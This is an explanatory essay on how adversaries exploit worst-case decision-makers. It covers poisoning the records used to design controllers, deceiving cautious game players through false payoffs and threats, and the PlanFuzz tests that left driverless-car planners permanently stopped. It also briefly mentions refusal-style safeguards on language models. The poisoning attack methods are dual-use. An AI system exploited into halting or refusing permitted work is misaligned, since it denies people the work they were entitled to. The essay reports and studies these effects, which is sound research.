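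An attacker can enlarge the set by tampering with the noise estimate. Suppose the designer estimated the bound of 0.1 from separate readings at x = 0 with u = 0, where the next state consists only of noise. If the attacker adds a false reading of 0.6, the designer raises the bound to 0.6. The honest reading of 1.5 is then consistent with any a from 0.9 to 2.1. The best choice is still k = 1.5, but its worst case is now 1.2 (0.6 from the uncertainty about a plus 0.6 from the noise), so no linear feedback is certifiably safe.

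A more complicated rule would not help. At x = 1, the next state could fall anywhere in an interval 2.4 wide, whatever the push, and the permitted interval is only 2 wide. Starting at 0 only delays the problem, because the worst case still reaches at least 0.6 after one step, 0.96 after two and 1.18 after three. The rule u = −1.5x would actually still be safe, since neither a nor the noise has changed. The harm here comes from caution, because a designer who relied on the best estimate of a would have chosen that rule.

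The attacker can instead displace the set by leaving the noise readings alone and changing the main reading from 1.5 to 0.3. The designer then believes that a lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and chooses u = −0.3x. Under this feedback, any deviation in the true system grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, so a deviation of 0.5 passes the limit after four steps, even without noise. A designer who used only the best estimate would have chosen the same feedback.

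| Records | Range for a | Feedback chosen | Worst next state the designer expects | Worst next state in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.4 to 1.6 | u = −1.5x | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| False noise reading | 0.9 to 2.1 | None | 1.2 at best | 0.1, if u = −1.5x |
| Main reading changed to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | u = −0.3x | 0.2 | 1.3 |

### Widening the set until nothing is safe

Simulations by van Waarde and colleagues show that a stabilising controller becomes harder to find when a wider set of systems fits the data, although the noise in them was not adversarial. They recorded 20 time steps from an unstable system with three state variables, and repeated this 100 times at each of six noise levels. They found a stabilising controller in all 100 cases at the lowest noise level and in 73 of 100 at the highest. The underlying system was the same throughout, so the failures came only from the wider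 set of systems that fitted the data.

Another experiment used controllers designed for a model of a fighter aircraft. Each score measured how strongly noise disturbed the aircraft, so lower was better. A designer who knew the aircraft exactly could achieve 1.000. With 750 noisy samples, the score was 1.007. It rose to 1.146 when the noise was ten times as large and to 3.579 when it was a hundred times as large. At two hundred times the original noise, no controller passed the test.

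The bound the designer assumes also affects performance. At the third noise level, tightening it by about a tenth improved the score from 3.579 to 2.706. Both bounds were correct, so the looser one worsened performance without making the guarantee more reliable. An attacker could do some harm just by persuading the designer to use a looser bound, even if a controller still exists.

Bad readings can also loosen a bound automatically. A reading that violates the assumed bound may leave no model that fits all the data. In that case, *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (2026), which estimates a position from measured distances, enlarges the bounds just enough for some small region to fit again. In its simulations, one measurement in ten could be wrong by as much as 50 percent, although the assumed bound was 2 percent. Enlarging the bounds keeps an accidental fault from halting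 the calculation, but it also lets false readings loosen them.

Takaki, Cetinkaya and Ishii (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Informativity for Observability*, designed an attack with the same aim as inflation. Engineers often want to certify that a system is observable, meaning that its sensors reveal enough to work out its whole state. The certificate requires every model that fits the data to be observable. The attack alters the records so that an unobservable model fits them, and the certificate fails although the real system is observable. In a simulated network of five linked nodes with sensors on two of them, altering one block of the records by about 0.4 percent was enough. Takaki and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the change an attacker needs, which is smaller for systems that are already close to being unobservable.

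Their network example works by displacement. It has no noise, so the honest records fit only one model, and the altered records fit only a different one. The designer gets no certificate, as after inflation, but the set no longer contains the true model. So whether an attack stops or misleads the designer depends both on which models it puts in the set and on whether the true one remains.

### Making the wrong system look right

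Most of the poisoning attacks in this literature either shift the set or mislead a designer who doesn't use one. *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) was the first study of such attacks. Its main target was a method in which the designer specifies how the controlled system should respond, then fits the controller's settings directly to the records. In the study's simulation of a flexible transmission, the attacker could alter the recorded inputs by at most 20 percent and the outputs by about 6 percent, measured over the whole record.

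The largest attack destabilized 88.9 percent of 512 simulated systems when the test inputs varied randomly. Random noise on the inputs did little harm, even at the 20 percent limit, so the damage came from how the attacker chose the changes. When the test input was a short pulse, no attack destabilized more than 47.1 percent of the systems. Engineers usually prefer varied inputs because they reveal more about a system, but here they made the strongest attacks more damaging.

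When the attacker could alter only the outputs, at most 0.2 percent of the systems became unstable. Russo and Proutiere suggest strict integrity checks on input data. But their attacker was trying to increase the designer's fitting error, and instability was a side effect. An attacker who aimed for instability might destabilize more systems by altering only the outputs.

Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) show in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* that an attacker can leave the inputs untouched and rewrite only the recorded states, without knowing the true system or the designer's method. This result is stronger than the one in the worked example, where changing the reading to 0.3 would not fool every designer. A designer who happened to choose u = −x would have considered it safe, and it would have kept the true system within the limit.

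If the attacker instead makes a look like −0.5, which is 2 below its true value, every feedback that stabilises the apparent system makes the true one unstable. A feedback u = −kx stabilises the apparent system only if −0.5 − k lies between −1 and 1. The corresponding number for the true system is 1.5 − k, which is 2 higher and so lies between 1 and 3, outside the stable range. Digge and colleagues prove the same result for linear systems with any number of state variables when the records are free of noise. They also prove that a smaller uniform shift always leaves some feedback that stabilises both systems.

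In a test of the attack on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables, the design software reported a stable controller, but the reactor's state diverged. The attack still worked with moderate noise in the records. Its weakness is that it must change the records substantially. When the false records had to form one continuous run, they grew exponentially away from the real ones, so an engineer who knew the reactor's normal range might have noticed. However, *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) shows that displaced data can destabilise a system and still pass an anomaly check that uses the designer's prior knowledge.

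These attacks do not depend on the designer planning for a worst case. Russo and Proutiere's designer fits a single controller without doing so, and the noise-free records in the proof by Digge and colleagues fit only one system. A worst-case designer who assumed a narrow noise bound would be just as vulnerable.

### Why records alone cannot reveal tampering

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) prove in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* that a designer cannot, in general, find false records before using them. In their setting, the input records and some of the output records are in protected storage, where nobody can alter them. An attacker can change the other output records in any way. The designer knows which records are protected, but not whether anyone has tampered with the rest.

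Tampering can provably go undetected, because one system's true records can be identical to another system's poisoned records. In the worked example, a false reading of 0.3 is what a system with a = 0.3 and no tampering would produce. Any test that accepts the true records must also accept the false ones. Knowing how many sensors' records the attacker could have altered doesn't solve the problem, because the designer doesn't know how the readings of different sensors should be related. An engineer with a trusted model of the sensors could compare their readings and look for contradictions.

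A second result concerns what unprotected records are worth to a worst-case designer. Let D be all the records and D_S the protected ones. If the attacker can change the unprotected records arbitrarily, the set of systems consistent with each is the same:

Σ(D) = Σ(D_S)

If a system fits the protected records, the designer can't use the unprotected records to rule it out, because an attack could explain any difference between those records and the system's predictions. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that no design method that uses the unprotected records can guarantee better worst-case performance than the best method that ignores them.

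If a safety limit applies to an output whose records are unprotected, then under fairly weak conditions some system that fits all the data will break the limit. The true system may be safe, but the designer cannot prove this from the records. Shinohara and colleagues therefore recommend protected storage for every output with a hard safety limit.

A designer who trusts open data can be misled, but one who assumes the data might be arbitrarily false can learn nothing from them, even when they are accurate. Similarly, an agent that suspects every alarm ends up ignoring the real ones. In the worked example, if the attacker could have changed the one reading by any amount, every value of a would remain possible and no feedback would be certifiably safe.

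### Assuming limited tampering

The designer can avoid both extremes by knowing a limit on what the attacker can do. Suppose the attacker in the worked example can change the main reading by at most f. The designer then knows that a lies within 0.1 + f of the reading. Setting k equal to the reading gives a worst case of 0.2 + f, which is safe as long as f is at most 0.8.

For example, an attacker who can change the reading by 0.5 might lower it from 1.5 to 1. The designer then considers values of a from 0.4 to 1.6 and chooses u = −x. The true next state is never larger than 0.6, so the system stays safe. The designer is as uncertain about a as in the inflation attack, where every value within 0.6 of the reading was possible. But the designer allows only for errors in old records and does not have to expect more noise while the controller is running, so a safe feedback still exists.

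Kaminaga and Sasahara (2025), in *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation*, develop the general version of this approach. They allow for bounded errors in all the recorded inputs and states, and give a test for whether one controller can stabilise every system that fits the data to within those errors. The test is exact if the errors meet a further condition on their form, which standard kinds of noise do. The method was designed for noise, and it protects against an attacker only if the attacker's changes also stay within the bound.

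Another approach assumes a limit on the number of false readings but allows each to be wrong by any amount. *Contractor Filters* (2026) uses this approach to estimate a system's state. It assumes that at most q of any ℓ consecutive measurements violate their bounds, and its estimate includes every state that agrees with at least ℓ − q of those ℓ measurements.

The same rule applies to *a* in the worked example. Suppose three readings at x = 1 are 1.5, 1.45 and 0.3, and the designer knows that at most one is false. The readings allow values of *a* from 1.4 to 1.6, from 1.35 to 1.55 and from 0.2 to 0.4, respectively. Only values between 1.4 and 1.55 agree with at least two readings, so the false one has no effect. A false reading closer to the others could widen the range, but it could not exclude the true value, which always agrees with the two correct readings. An attacker who controlled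 two readings could set both to 0.3, which would move the range to 0.2 to 0.4 and exclude the true value.

This is consistent with the result that limiting the number of corrupted sensors is not enough, because here the designer also knows that all three readings measure the same thing. Shinohara and colleagues' designer lacks that knowledge. In both approaches, the limit must also come from outside the suspect records, for example from knowledge of who could access them. The attacker can displace the set if the limit is too low, and there may be no safe controller if it is too high.

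### Using live measurements to repair old records

Shinohara and colleagues propose a defence that relies on trusted data, so it needs no limit on the tampering. It builds on data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), which predicts what a system will do by combining stretches of its recorded behaviour, so false records make its predictions wrong. DeePC chooses inputs that should make the system track a target while respecting the limits, applies the first few, then plans again with the latest measurements.

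Secure DeePC begins by using only the protected records. It ignores targets and limits for the other outputs, and adds a small random signal to the inputs so that the live measurements reveal more about the system. Once it has enough varied data, it learns how the unprotected outputs depend on recent inputs and protected outputs. It then applies this relationship to the old protected records to calculate the correct values for nearly all of the unprotected ones. Any difference from the stored values reveals the tampering. The controller then switches to ordinary DeePC with the repaired records.

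The repair is exact if the system is linear and noise-free and the protected outputs determine its whole state. The method also assumes that the live measurements have not been falsified. They supply information missing from the stored records, so the method can detect attacks that are undetectable from the records alone. Shinohara and colleagues prove that, after a finite time, the controller performs as well as one designed with an exact model. This result also requires that the inputs in the original test were varied enough and that the planning problem has a solution when the controller switches and at every step afterwards.

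One test of Secure DeePC used a simulated cart balancing an inverted pendulum. The attacker falsified the record of the cart's velocity, while the records of the cart's position and the pendulum's angle were protected. A standard form of DeePC lost control in all 20 trials, which had different starting positions. A controller that used only the protected records followed its targets well but broke the velocity limit. Secure DeePC also broke that limit slightly at the start, before it had repaired the records, and then stayed within all the limits.

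The early violation matters if breaking the limit even once could cause an accident. Until the repair is complete, Secure DeePC cannot guarantee that unprotected outputs stay within their limits, so the outputs that matter most to safety still need protected storage. Noise would prevent an exact repair. An adversary who could inject false observations while the controller was running would corrupt the measurements the repair depends on. Shinohara and colleagues leave attacks on both stored and live data to future work.

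## What can an opponent gain from a player known to be cautious?

An opponent that knows a player always guards against the worst case can predict what the player will do and act accordingly, so it may not need to falsify any evidence. How much this knowledge helps depends largely on whether the two sides' interests are directly opposed.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which Cheng's proof relies on, for every such game with finitely many actions. A player's security level is the highest average payoff it can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Under the theorem, if both players can randomise, this level equals the lowest average payoff the opponent can hold the player to, and this amount is the value of the game. A maximin player therefore averages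 at least as much as any player could expect against a perfect opponent.

Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 3 if both show heads and 1 if both show tails, and loses 1 if the coins differ. If the first player randomly shows heads a third of the time, it averages 1/3 whatever the opponent shows. Announcing this strategy in advance wouldn't let the opponent lower that average, as long as the opponent can't see each choice before making its own.

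The maximin player wins less than it could against a weak opponent. If the opponent shows heads every time, the maximin player still averages 1/3, although it could average 3.

### The game of chicken

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. Each cell gives the player's payoff, then the opponent's.

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
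| Player swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Player goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player who swerves with probability p is guaranteed an expected payoff of only p, because the opponent may go straight. The maximin strategy is therefore to swerve every time, which guarantees a payoff of 1. An opponent who knows this goes straight and gets 4, while the player gets only the guaranteed 1.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium in which each driver swerves half the time. Each driver then gets 2 on average whether they swerve or go straight, so neither can do better by changing strategy. A cautious player gets 1 less than in this equilibrium, and the opponent gets 2 more. A pedestrian who steps in front of a driverless car that always brakes is playing much the same game.

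Swerving is still the right reply to an opponent who goes straight. The cautious player loses because the opponent can predict that it will swerve, and so has no reason to swerve too. An ordinary expected-value maximiser would also swerve if it were sure that the opponent would go straight, but the opponent would first have to convince it. If both drivers are cautious, both swerve and get 3, more than in the mixed equilibrium.

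The mixed strategy is also risky, since it averages only 0.5 against an opponent who always goes straight. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) uses a version in which each driver loses 10 in a crash. If only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1, and if both swerve, neither gains or loses. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver loses 0.1 on average, while a cautious driver loses 1 against an opponent who exploits that caution. But a driver playing the equilibrium strategy loses 1.9 on average against someone who never swerves.

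An opponent can also gain from a player's caution without making the player worse off than in equilibrium. In another of Ganzfried's examples, a defender protects one of three targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. The equilibrium strategy protects the second target 47 percent of the time, while the cautious maximin strategy protects it only 1 percent of the time. An attacker who knows the defender is cautious attacks that target, which raises the attacker's average payoff from about 1.61 to 3.58. The defender averages about −0.96 with either strategy, but with the equilibrium strategy it could have lost as much as 3.06 against an attacker with different aims.

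Sass (2013), in *Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity*, reports a result by Pruzhansky on when a player loses nothing, in this sense, by being cautious. The game must have an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, and a maximin strategy that earns the same whatever the opponent does. The security game meets both conditions. Chicken fails the second because its maximin strategy, swerving, earns either 3 or 1 depending on the opponent's move.

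A firm's caution can help or hurt its rivals, depending on how they compete. *Ambiguity and Social Interaction* (Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper, 2007) finds that pessimism raises prices when firms compete by choosing how much to produce. A pessimistic firm fears that its rivals will produce a lot, so it produces less, which helps them. When firms compete on price, pessimism lowers prices, because a pessimistic firm fears being undercut and lowers its own price, which hurts its rivals.

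Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020), in *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, measure how much players who are unsure of their own payoffs lose by being cautious. They define this loss as the extra profit a player would make with less uncertainty if the other players kept their actions fixed. When players who plan for the worst case are in equilibrium, none of them could gain more than this amount by changing its action in the game without uncertainty. The measure is less useful against an opponent who adapts. In chicken, a comparable measure would put the loss at zero, because swerving is the best reply once the opponent has decided to go straight.

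### Planting a false preference

So far the opponent has only needed to know the player's decision rule. It may gain more by also lying about what it wants. *Inception* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who spreads false information about its own payoffs. This may be easier than falsifying the victim's payoffs, which the victim often knows well. The table shows the true payoffs in the paper's example, with the victim's listed first.

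| | Attacker plays Left | Attacker plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Victim plays Up | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Victim plays Down | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Left is never worse for the attacker than Right, so a victim who knows these payoffs expects Left and plays Down. The victim gets 1 and the attacker gets 0. Suppose the attacker instead spreads the false story that Right always pays it slightly more than Left. The victim then expects Right and plays Up, so the attacker plays Left and gets 5, while the victim gets 0.

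The victim turns the reported payoffs into a set of strategies the attacker might use, then plays its best worst-case reply to that set. The attacker knows both sides' true payoffs and how the victim forms the set. McMahan and colleagues assume the set consists of mixtures of a limited number of basic strategies. They prove that the attacker can then find its own best worst-case strategy in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the game grows. In a single-round game, the attacker solves one linear program to predict what the victim will do and a second to find how to exploit it.

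The attacker chooses its lie only from false payoffs that make one of its actions strictly best. For each such action, it works out how the victim would reply and how much it could gain by then taking a different action. In games with several rounds, it starts from the last round and works backwards. This method finds the best lie of this type in polynomial time, though a more complicated lie might do better.

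The last result also assumes that the victim, once told that one action is strictly best for the attacker, rules out all the others. The victim's set then contains only one strategy, which is wrong, so this is displacement, and the attacker exploits the victim's trust in the report. A victim that allowed for every strategy would play Up and Down equally often and guarantee itself 1/2.

A little distrust wouldn't help the victim. Suppose the victim assumes the attacker may play Left with probability up to δ. Up is then worth at least 1 − δ, so the victim keeps playing Up until δ reaches 1/2, and then switches to the even mix.

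The attacker also gains when the victim distrusts it completely. It plays Left against the even mix and averages 2.5, but would get nothing from a victim who knew the truth. McMahan and colleagues note that their method also finds the attacker's best strategy against a victim who ignores the report. The attacker therefore benefits when the victim believes its lies and, to a lesser extent, when it is known to lie.

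*A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games* (Gould and Vamvoudakis, 2025) studies lies about payoffs that both sides share. Suppose an intruder attacks one of two servers while a defender protects one. Server A is worth 4 to the intruder and server B is worth 2, but a protected server is worth nothing. The intruder should attack A a third of the time, which guarantees an average of 4/3.

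The defender now makes B look as if it is worth only 1. To keep its expected payoff the same whichever target the defender protects, the intruder has to attack B more often, and it attacks A only a fifth of the time. The defender protects B every time, so the intruder averages 0.8.

Gould and Vamvoudakis prove that an intruder who suspects a lie, and prepares for the worst one within a known limit, acts exactly as it would if it believed everything. In their model, the deceiver can use the largest permitted lie to misstate the payoffs of the action it actually takes. This lowers the intruder's payoff by the same amount whatever the intruder does, so preparing for the worst lie doesn't change which action is best. The payoff the intruder can guarantee itself falls by the full size of the possible lie. If the lie can be as large as 1, the guaranteed payoff in the example is −0.2. An intruder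 who knew that some of the payoffs were more reliable than others might do better. Von Neumann's theorem protects a maximin player from anything the opponent does in the game, but it assumes that the player knows the true payoffs.

### Threats

A threat normally has to be believable to work. In the game of chicken, for example, a driver might throw away the steering wheel to prove that they will go straight. An opponent threatening a maximin player needs no such proof because, as Ganzfried points out, the player assumes that opponents will try to hurt it even when this is against their own interests.

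Suppose an opponent demands a payment of 6 and threatens to cause a loss of 10 otherwise. A player that thinks there is a 20 percent chance the opponent will carry out the threat expects to lose 2 by refusing, so it refuses. A maximin player that treats the threat as possible compares a loss of 10 with a payment of 6 and pays. It would pay even if carrying out the threat would ruin the opponent.

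But this player takes the threat seriously while trusting the opponent not to do the damage if paid. If its ambiguity set also includes an opponent who takes the money and then does the damage, the player could lose 16 by paying and at most 10 by refusing, so it refuses. Extortion therefore works best on a player that assumes the worst about threats but trusts promises, and an adversary might build a reputation for keeping its promises to earn that trust.

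A player who tries to learn what its opponent wants can face a similar threat. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) considers a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who then responds. Because the leader first learns how the follower responds to different strategies, the follower has a reason to respond falsely. It can choose the outcome it wants and respond to every other strategy in the way that hurts the leader most. This works for exactly those outcomes that give the leader at least its security level. The paper also shows that the follower can efficiently compute false payoffs that get it the best of these outcomes.

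A version of their example shows how much a follower can gain at the leader's expense by acting as if its payoffs were different. The leader earns 1 if it plays Top and the follower plays Left, and nothing otherwise. Left gives the follower 1 if the leader plays Bottom and 0 if it plays Top, while Right always gives the follower 0.1. The leader's best commitment is to play Top 90 percent of the time, the highest rate at which Left is still as good as Right for the follower. The follower is assumed to break ties in the leader's favour, so it plays Left, and the leader averages 0.9 and the follower 0.1. If the follower instead behaves as if Right were worth 0.99, the leader reduces Top to 1 percent. The leader then averages 0.01 and the follower 0.99.

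This leader tries to do as well as possible against the opponent it thinks it has, rather than reasoning about the worst case. The follower can still push its payoff close to its security level of 0.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) proposes a defence in which the leader commits in advance to a strategy for each type of follower it might seem to face, allowing for the possibility that one type will imitate another. In the example, the leader could play Top 90 percent of the time whatever the follower does. This earns nothing if the follower really does value Right at 0.99, but on average it is better than giving in unless such followers make up about 99 percent of the total. A leader who took the worst case over the two types would play Top only 1 percent of the time, because this guarantees 0.01 and playing it 90 percent of the time guarantees nothing, so the follower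 would get what it wanted without having to pretend.

When every action has the same worst case, a maximin player has no reason to prefer any of them. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model* (Nehama, 2016) illustrates this with two people who want to meet at one of four places on a street. If the other person might go to either end, every choice could lead to a missed meeting. The maximin rule then treats a middle location, where a meeting is impossible, as no worse than an end. By Nehama's formula, more than 96 percent of the possible combinations of plans are equilibria in this example. An opponent could steer such a player to any location by guaranteeing a payment of one cent there. Nehama proposes breaking ties by the best possible outcome, but the guaranteed cent would still work because it removes the tie.

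### Ambiguity as a strategy

Players usually randomise with known odds, as with a die. *Ellsberg games* (Riedel and Sass, 2014) also lets them use devices with unknown odds, such as an urn whose exact contents nobody knows. This resembles the ambiguous tests used in persuasion, but here the opponent is vague about its own actions.

Sass illustrates the idea with a peace negotiation between two small countries, A and B, overseen by a superpower. If both choose peace, each of the three gets a payoff of 4. If either chooses war, the superpower can't tell which one started it, and must punish one and support the other. A country that breaks the peace gets 0 if the superpower punishes it and 9 if the superpower punishes the other.

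Let p be the probability that the superpower punishes A. War is then worth 9(1 − p) to A and 9p to B, so A keeps the peace only if p is at least 5/9, and B only if p is at most 4/9. No value of p deters both. In the only ordinary equilibrium, war is certain, the two countries average 4.5 each, and the superpower averages 0.5.

Now suppose the superpower uses a device for which p could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. If both countries are maximin agents, A plans for 0.6 and B for 0.4, and each values war at 3.6, so both choose peace. The superpower's payoff rises to 4, while each country gets 0.5 less than in the ordinary equilibrium. As with the coded light, the manipulation works because the two worst cases could never both be true.

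Sass connects this example to the talks between Egypt and Israel after the 1973 war. In Henry Kissinger's account, the talks succeeded partly because each side feared that the United States would punish it if they broke down. This is weak evidence for the theory, because two governments that each thought punishment fairly likely would have behaved the same way.

Deliberate ambiguity has limits. Sass shows that it doesn't change the value of a two-player zero-sum game. In many other two-player games, a player can make itself immune by choosing a mixture that earns the same against everything. If a player's payoffs are a and b for its first action against the opponent's two actions, and c and d for its second, it should play the first action with probability

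P = (d − c) / (a − b − c + d)

provided this lies between 0 and 1. In the coin game, the formula gives heads a third of the time. In the *Inception* example, it gives the even mix. In both games this is also the maximin strategy, and Sass proves that the two coincide whenever there is an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions and both have the same number of actions. Caution is then the defence against ambiguity. In chicken, however, the formula gives P = 2, which isn't a probability, so the player cannot make itself immune.

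*Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) finds that an employer can profit from a worker's ambiguity aversion by offering a vague contract, but only if the worker cannot randomise between actions. Economists disagree about whether randomising mentally removes ambiguity. Randomising wouldn't help country A in any case, because A has only one ambiguous option, and mixing war with peace brings A's worst case below the 4 that peace guarantees.

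### Do people play this way?

Experiments suggest that an opponent who assumed people were maximin players would often be wrong. Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*, tested 1,500 people in Spain, in groups of five. Each person had 5 euros in a shared safe. Members could pay to help protect the safe from theft, and the protection worked better if the group's contributions reached a threshold. The researchers gave some groups exact odds and others only a range for the chance of theft, the size of the threshold, or both.

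A maximin model predicted the highest contributions when both were ambiguous, but ambiguity had no effect on average. The sample was large enough that low statistical power is an unlikely explanation. However, the instructions didn't draw attention to the missing odds, and many participants may have treated a range much like a single number. The ambiguity also came from the situation, not from an opponent trying to exploit it.

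Other studies that Brañas-Garza and colleagues review have mixed results. Ivanov used games to classify people's attitudes to ambiguity and found 22 percent averse, 46 percent neutral and 32 percent attracted to it. Kelsey and Le Roux found that players tend to avoid ambiguous strategies in coordination games, and that ambiguity about other players' choices has a larger effect than ambiguity in individual decisions. An opponent can rely much more on the caution of a machine whose designers have published its decision rule than on a person's.

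### Exploiting mistakes without giving up the guarantee

A cautious player can also take advantage of its opponent. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes safe opponent exploitation as profiting from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed how to do this in repeated zero-sum games. The player tracks how much it has gained from the opponent's mistakes beyond the value of the game, and in each round it may risk up to that amount on a guess about what the opponent will do.

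Suppose two players match pennies for a stake of 1, so the value of the game is 0, but the opponent can also fold, which gives the player 0.5. The player starts by showing heads half the time. If the opponent folds, the player has an allowance of 0.5. If the player then suspects that the opponent favours heads, it can show heads with 75 percent probability. On average, this wins 0.5 if the opponent shows heads and loses 0.5 if the opponent shows tails. In the worst case, the player is back at 0 after two rounds. If the player guesses right, its allowance grows to 1, and it can show heads with certainty in the next round.

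This also protects the player against an opponent who plants a false pattern, because the size of the player's allowance depends on the opponent's actual mistakes. The observed pattern affects how the player uses that allowance. The opponent could show heads many times to look predictable, then switch to tails. But it gives up nothing by showing heads against an even mix, so the player earns no allowance and keeps mixing evenly. An opponent who folds to tempt the player into gambling can win back only what it gave away.

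Playing this safely lets some mistakes go unpunished. In the earlier coin game, the maximin strategy averages 1/3 whatever the opponent shows, so the player never gets the allowance it would need to exploit an opponent who always shows heads.

Nobody can compute an exact equilibrium for a game as large as no-limit poker, so a player may not be able to guarantee the value of the game. Jeary and Turrini instead use the worst-case payoff of the player's actual strategy, which gives a lower but achievable guarantee. Poker players also often fold without showing their cards, which makes their mistakes hard to identify. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) measures how much of this hidden behaviour a player can uncover without endangering its guarantee. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) adds a check in which the player calculates how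 much a perfect opponent could take from each proposed strategy and limits its risk accordingly.

Outside zero-sum games, a player using this approach may never earn anything to risk. In repeated chicken, a cautious player earns an allowance only when the opponent swerves. An opponent who knows that the player always swerves will go straight every time, so the player gets exactly its security level of 1.

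Ganzfried's safe equilibrium can protect a cautious player from exploitation by limiting how hostile it assumes its opponent to be. The player assumes that the opponent is trying to hurt it with probability ε and is otherwise pursuing its own interests. In the chicken game with payoffs from 0 to 4, the player can keep swerving only half the time if ε is at most 1/2, which gives a self-interested opponent a reason to swerve as well. In Ganzfried's version, where a player loses 10 in a crash, the limit is 0.1. If ε is above the limit, the player always swerves.

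## Have cautious systems been stopped this way in tests or in use?

Researchers have stopped several kinds of cautious system in tests, including driverless-car software, image classifiers and the safeguards on language models. Few of these systems compare actions by their worst outcomes. Most fall back on a supposedly safe action, such as braking, refusing or calling a human, when a measure of danger or doubt crosses a threshold. The tests are good evidence that adversaries can exploit caution, but weaker evidence that they can exploit maximin agents.

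### Driverless cars and harmless objects

The clearest test is in *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which studied behavioural planning. This part of a driverless car's software decides whether to keep going, stop or change lanes once the sensors have detected what is nearby.

Their attacker cannot tamper with the car's software or sensors. It can only add ordinary objects and road users where the rules of the road allow them, such as cardboard boxes or bicycles beside the lane, pedestrians on the pavement, or other cars driving legally. A box in the middle of the lane doesn't count as an attack, because a car ought to stop for it. The attack works even though the researchers gave the planner the true size and position of every object, so faulty sensors cannot explain the failures.

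Wan and colleagues wrote rules, called planning invariants, to separate excessive caution from good sense. Each rule specifies a driving situation, where objects may be added, and what the car should still do. For example, a car following its lane should keep going if every stationary object is outside that lane. Their testing program, PlanFuzz, searches for an arrangement of objects that makes the planner break a rule. It starts with random arrangements, keeps the ones that bring the planner's code closest to a wrong decision, and varies them. Because it measures this closeness, it can make progress while the car is still driving normally.

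PlanFuzz found nine faults across three planners, two from different versions of Baidu's Apollo system and one from Autoware, another open-source driving system. The tests used 40 simulated drives covering eight driving situations.

| Planner | Driving task | What triggered the fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | A car following behind | Car may never reach its destination |
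| Apollo | Passing a stopped vehicle | Another vehicle or object in front of it | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Passing a stopped vehicle | A stationary object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing at traffic lights | A pedestrian standing nearby | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing at traffic lights | A pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Crossing at a stop sign | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |
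| Autoware | Following a lane | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Cars moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |

Eight of the nine faults could keep the car from reaching its destination, and seven of those could stop it permanently. The faults in Apollo 5.0 were still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time. When the researchers reran PlanFuzz from starting points where it had already succeeded, it found each fault again in 46 seconds on average, while a general-purpose testing tool found none of them in 24 hours. But PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code, which someone attacking a commercial robotaxi would not normally have.

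### Why a fixed safety margin stops the car

The faults involving stationary objects beside the lane come from a fixed safety margin. Apollo 5.0 adds 0.4 metres to the side of each stationary object, then checks whether the remaining gap is at least the car's assumed width of 2.11 metres. If there are objects just outside both edges of a lane 2.7 metres wide, about the minimum for a city street, the planner subtracts 0.4 metres on each side. That leaves a gap of 1.9 metres, so the planner treats the empty lane as too narrow for the car. If the road has only one lane, the car stops and stays there. The same thing happens in any lane narrower than 2.91 metres.

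Autoware uses a margin of 1.2 metres, so the fault affects single-lane roads up to 4.35 metres wide. In a simulation, a car running Autoware stopped about 10 metres before two boxes and was still there half an hour later. The researchers then confirmed from the code that the car would never move.

A margin of this kind is a crude form of worst-case reasoning. The planner treats each object as if it might be 0.4 or 1.2 metres closer than the sensors report, and drives only if some path would still be safe. The attacker cannot widen the margin around any one object but can add more objects, each with its own margin. The planner also does not learn from its observations, so a box that hasn't moved for half an hour gets the same margin as one that has just appeared.

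However, neither planner compares the worst result of driving on with the worst result of stopping. Wan and colleagues note that an unnecessary stop could cause a rear-end collision or block the road outside a fire station. A maximin agent that considered these outcomes might prefer to drive slowly past the boxes. The experiment is therefore most informative about systems that treat one action as safe without checking, which a maximin agent need not do.

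Five of the other faults come from how Apollo judges other road users' intentions. At a four-way stop, for example, the car waits for any vehicle or bicycle that arrived first. Apollo counts a bicycle as waiting if it is within 5 metres of a lane, even if it is parked off the road. Because the parked bicycle never moves, the car waits indefinitely. This is a mistake about what the bicycle will do, which a planner that relied on a single best estimate could also make.

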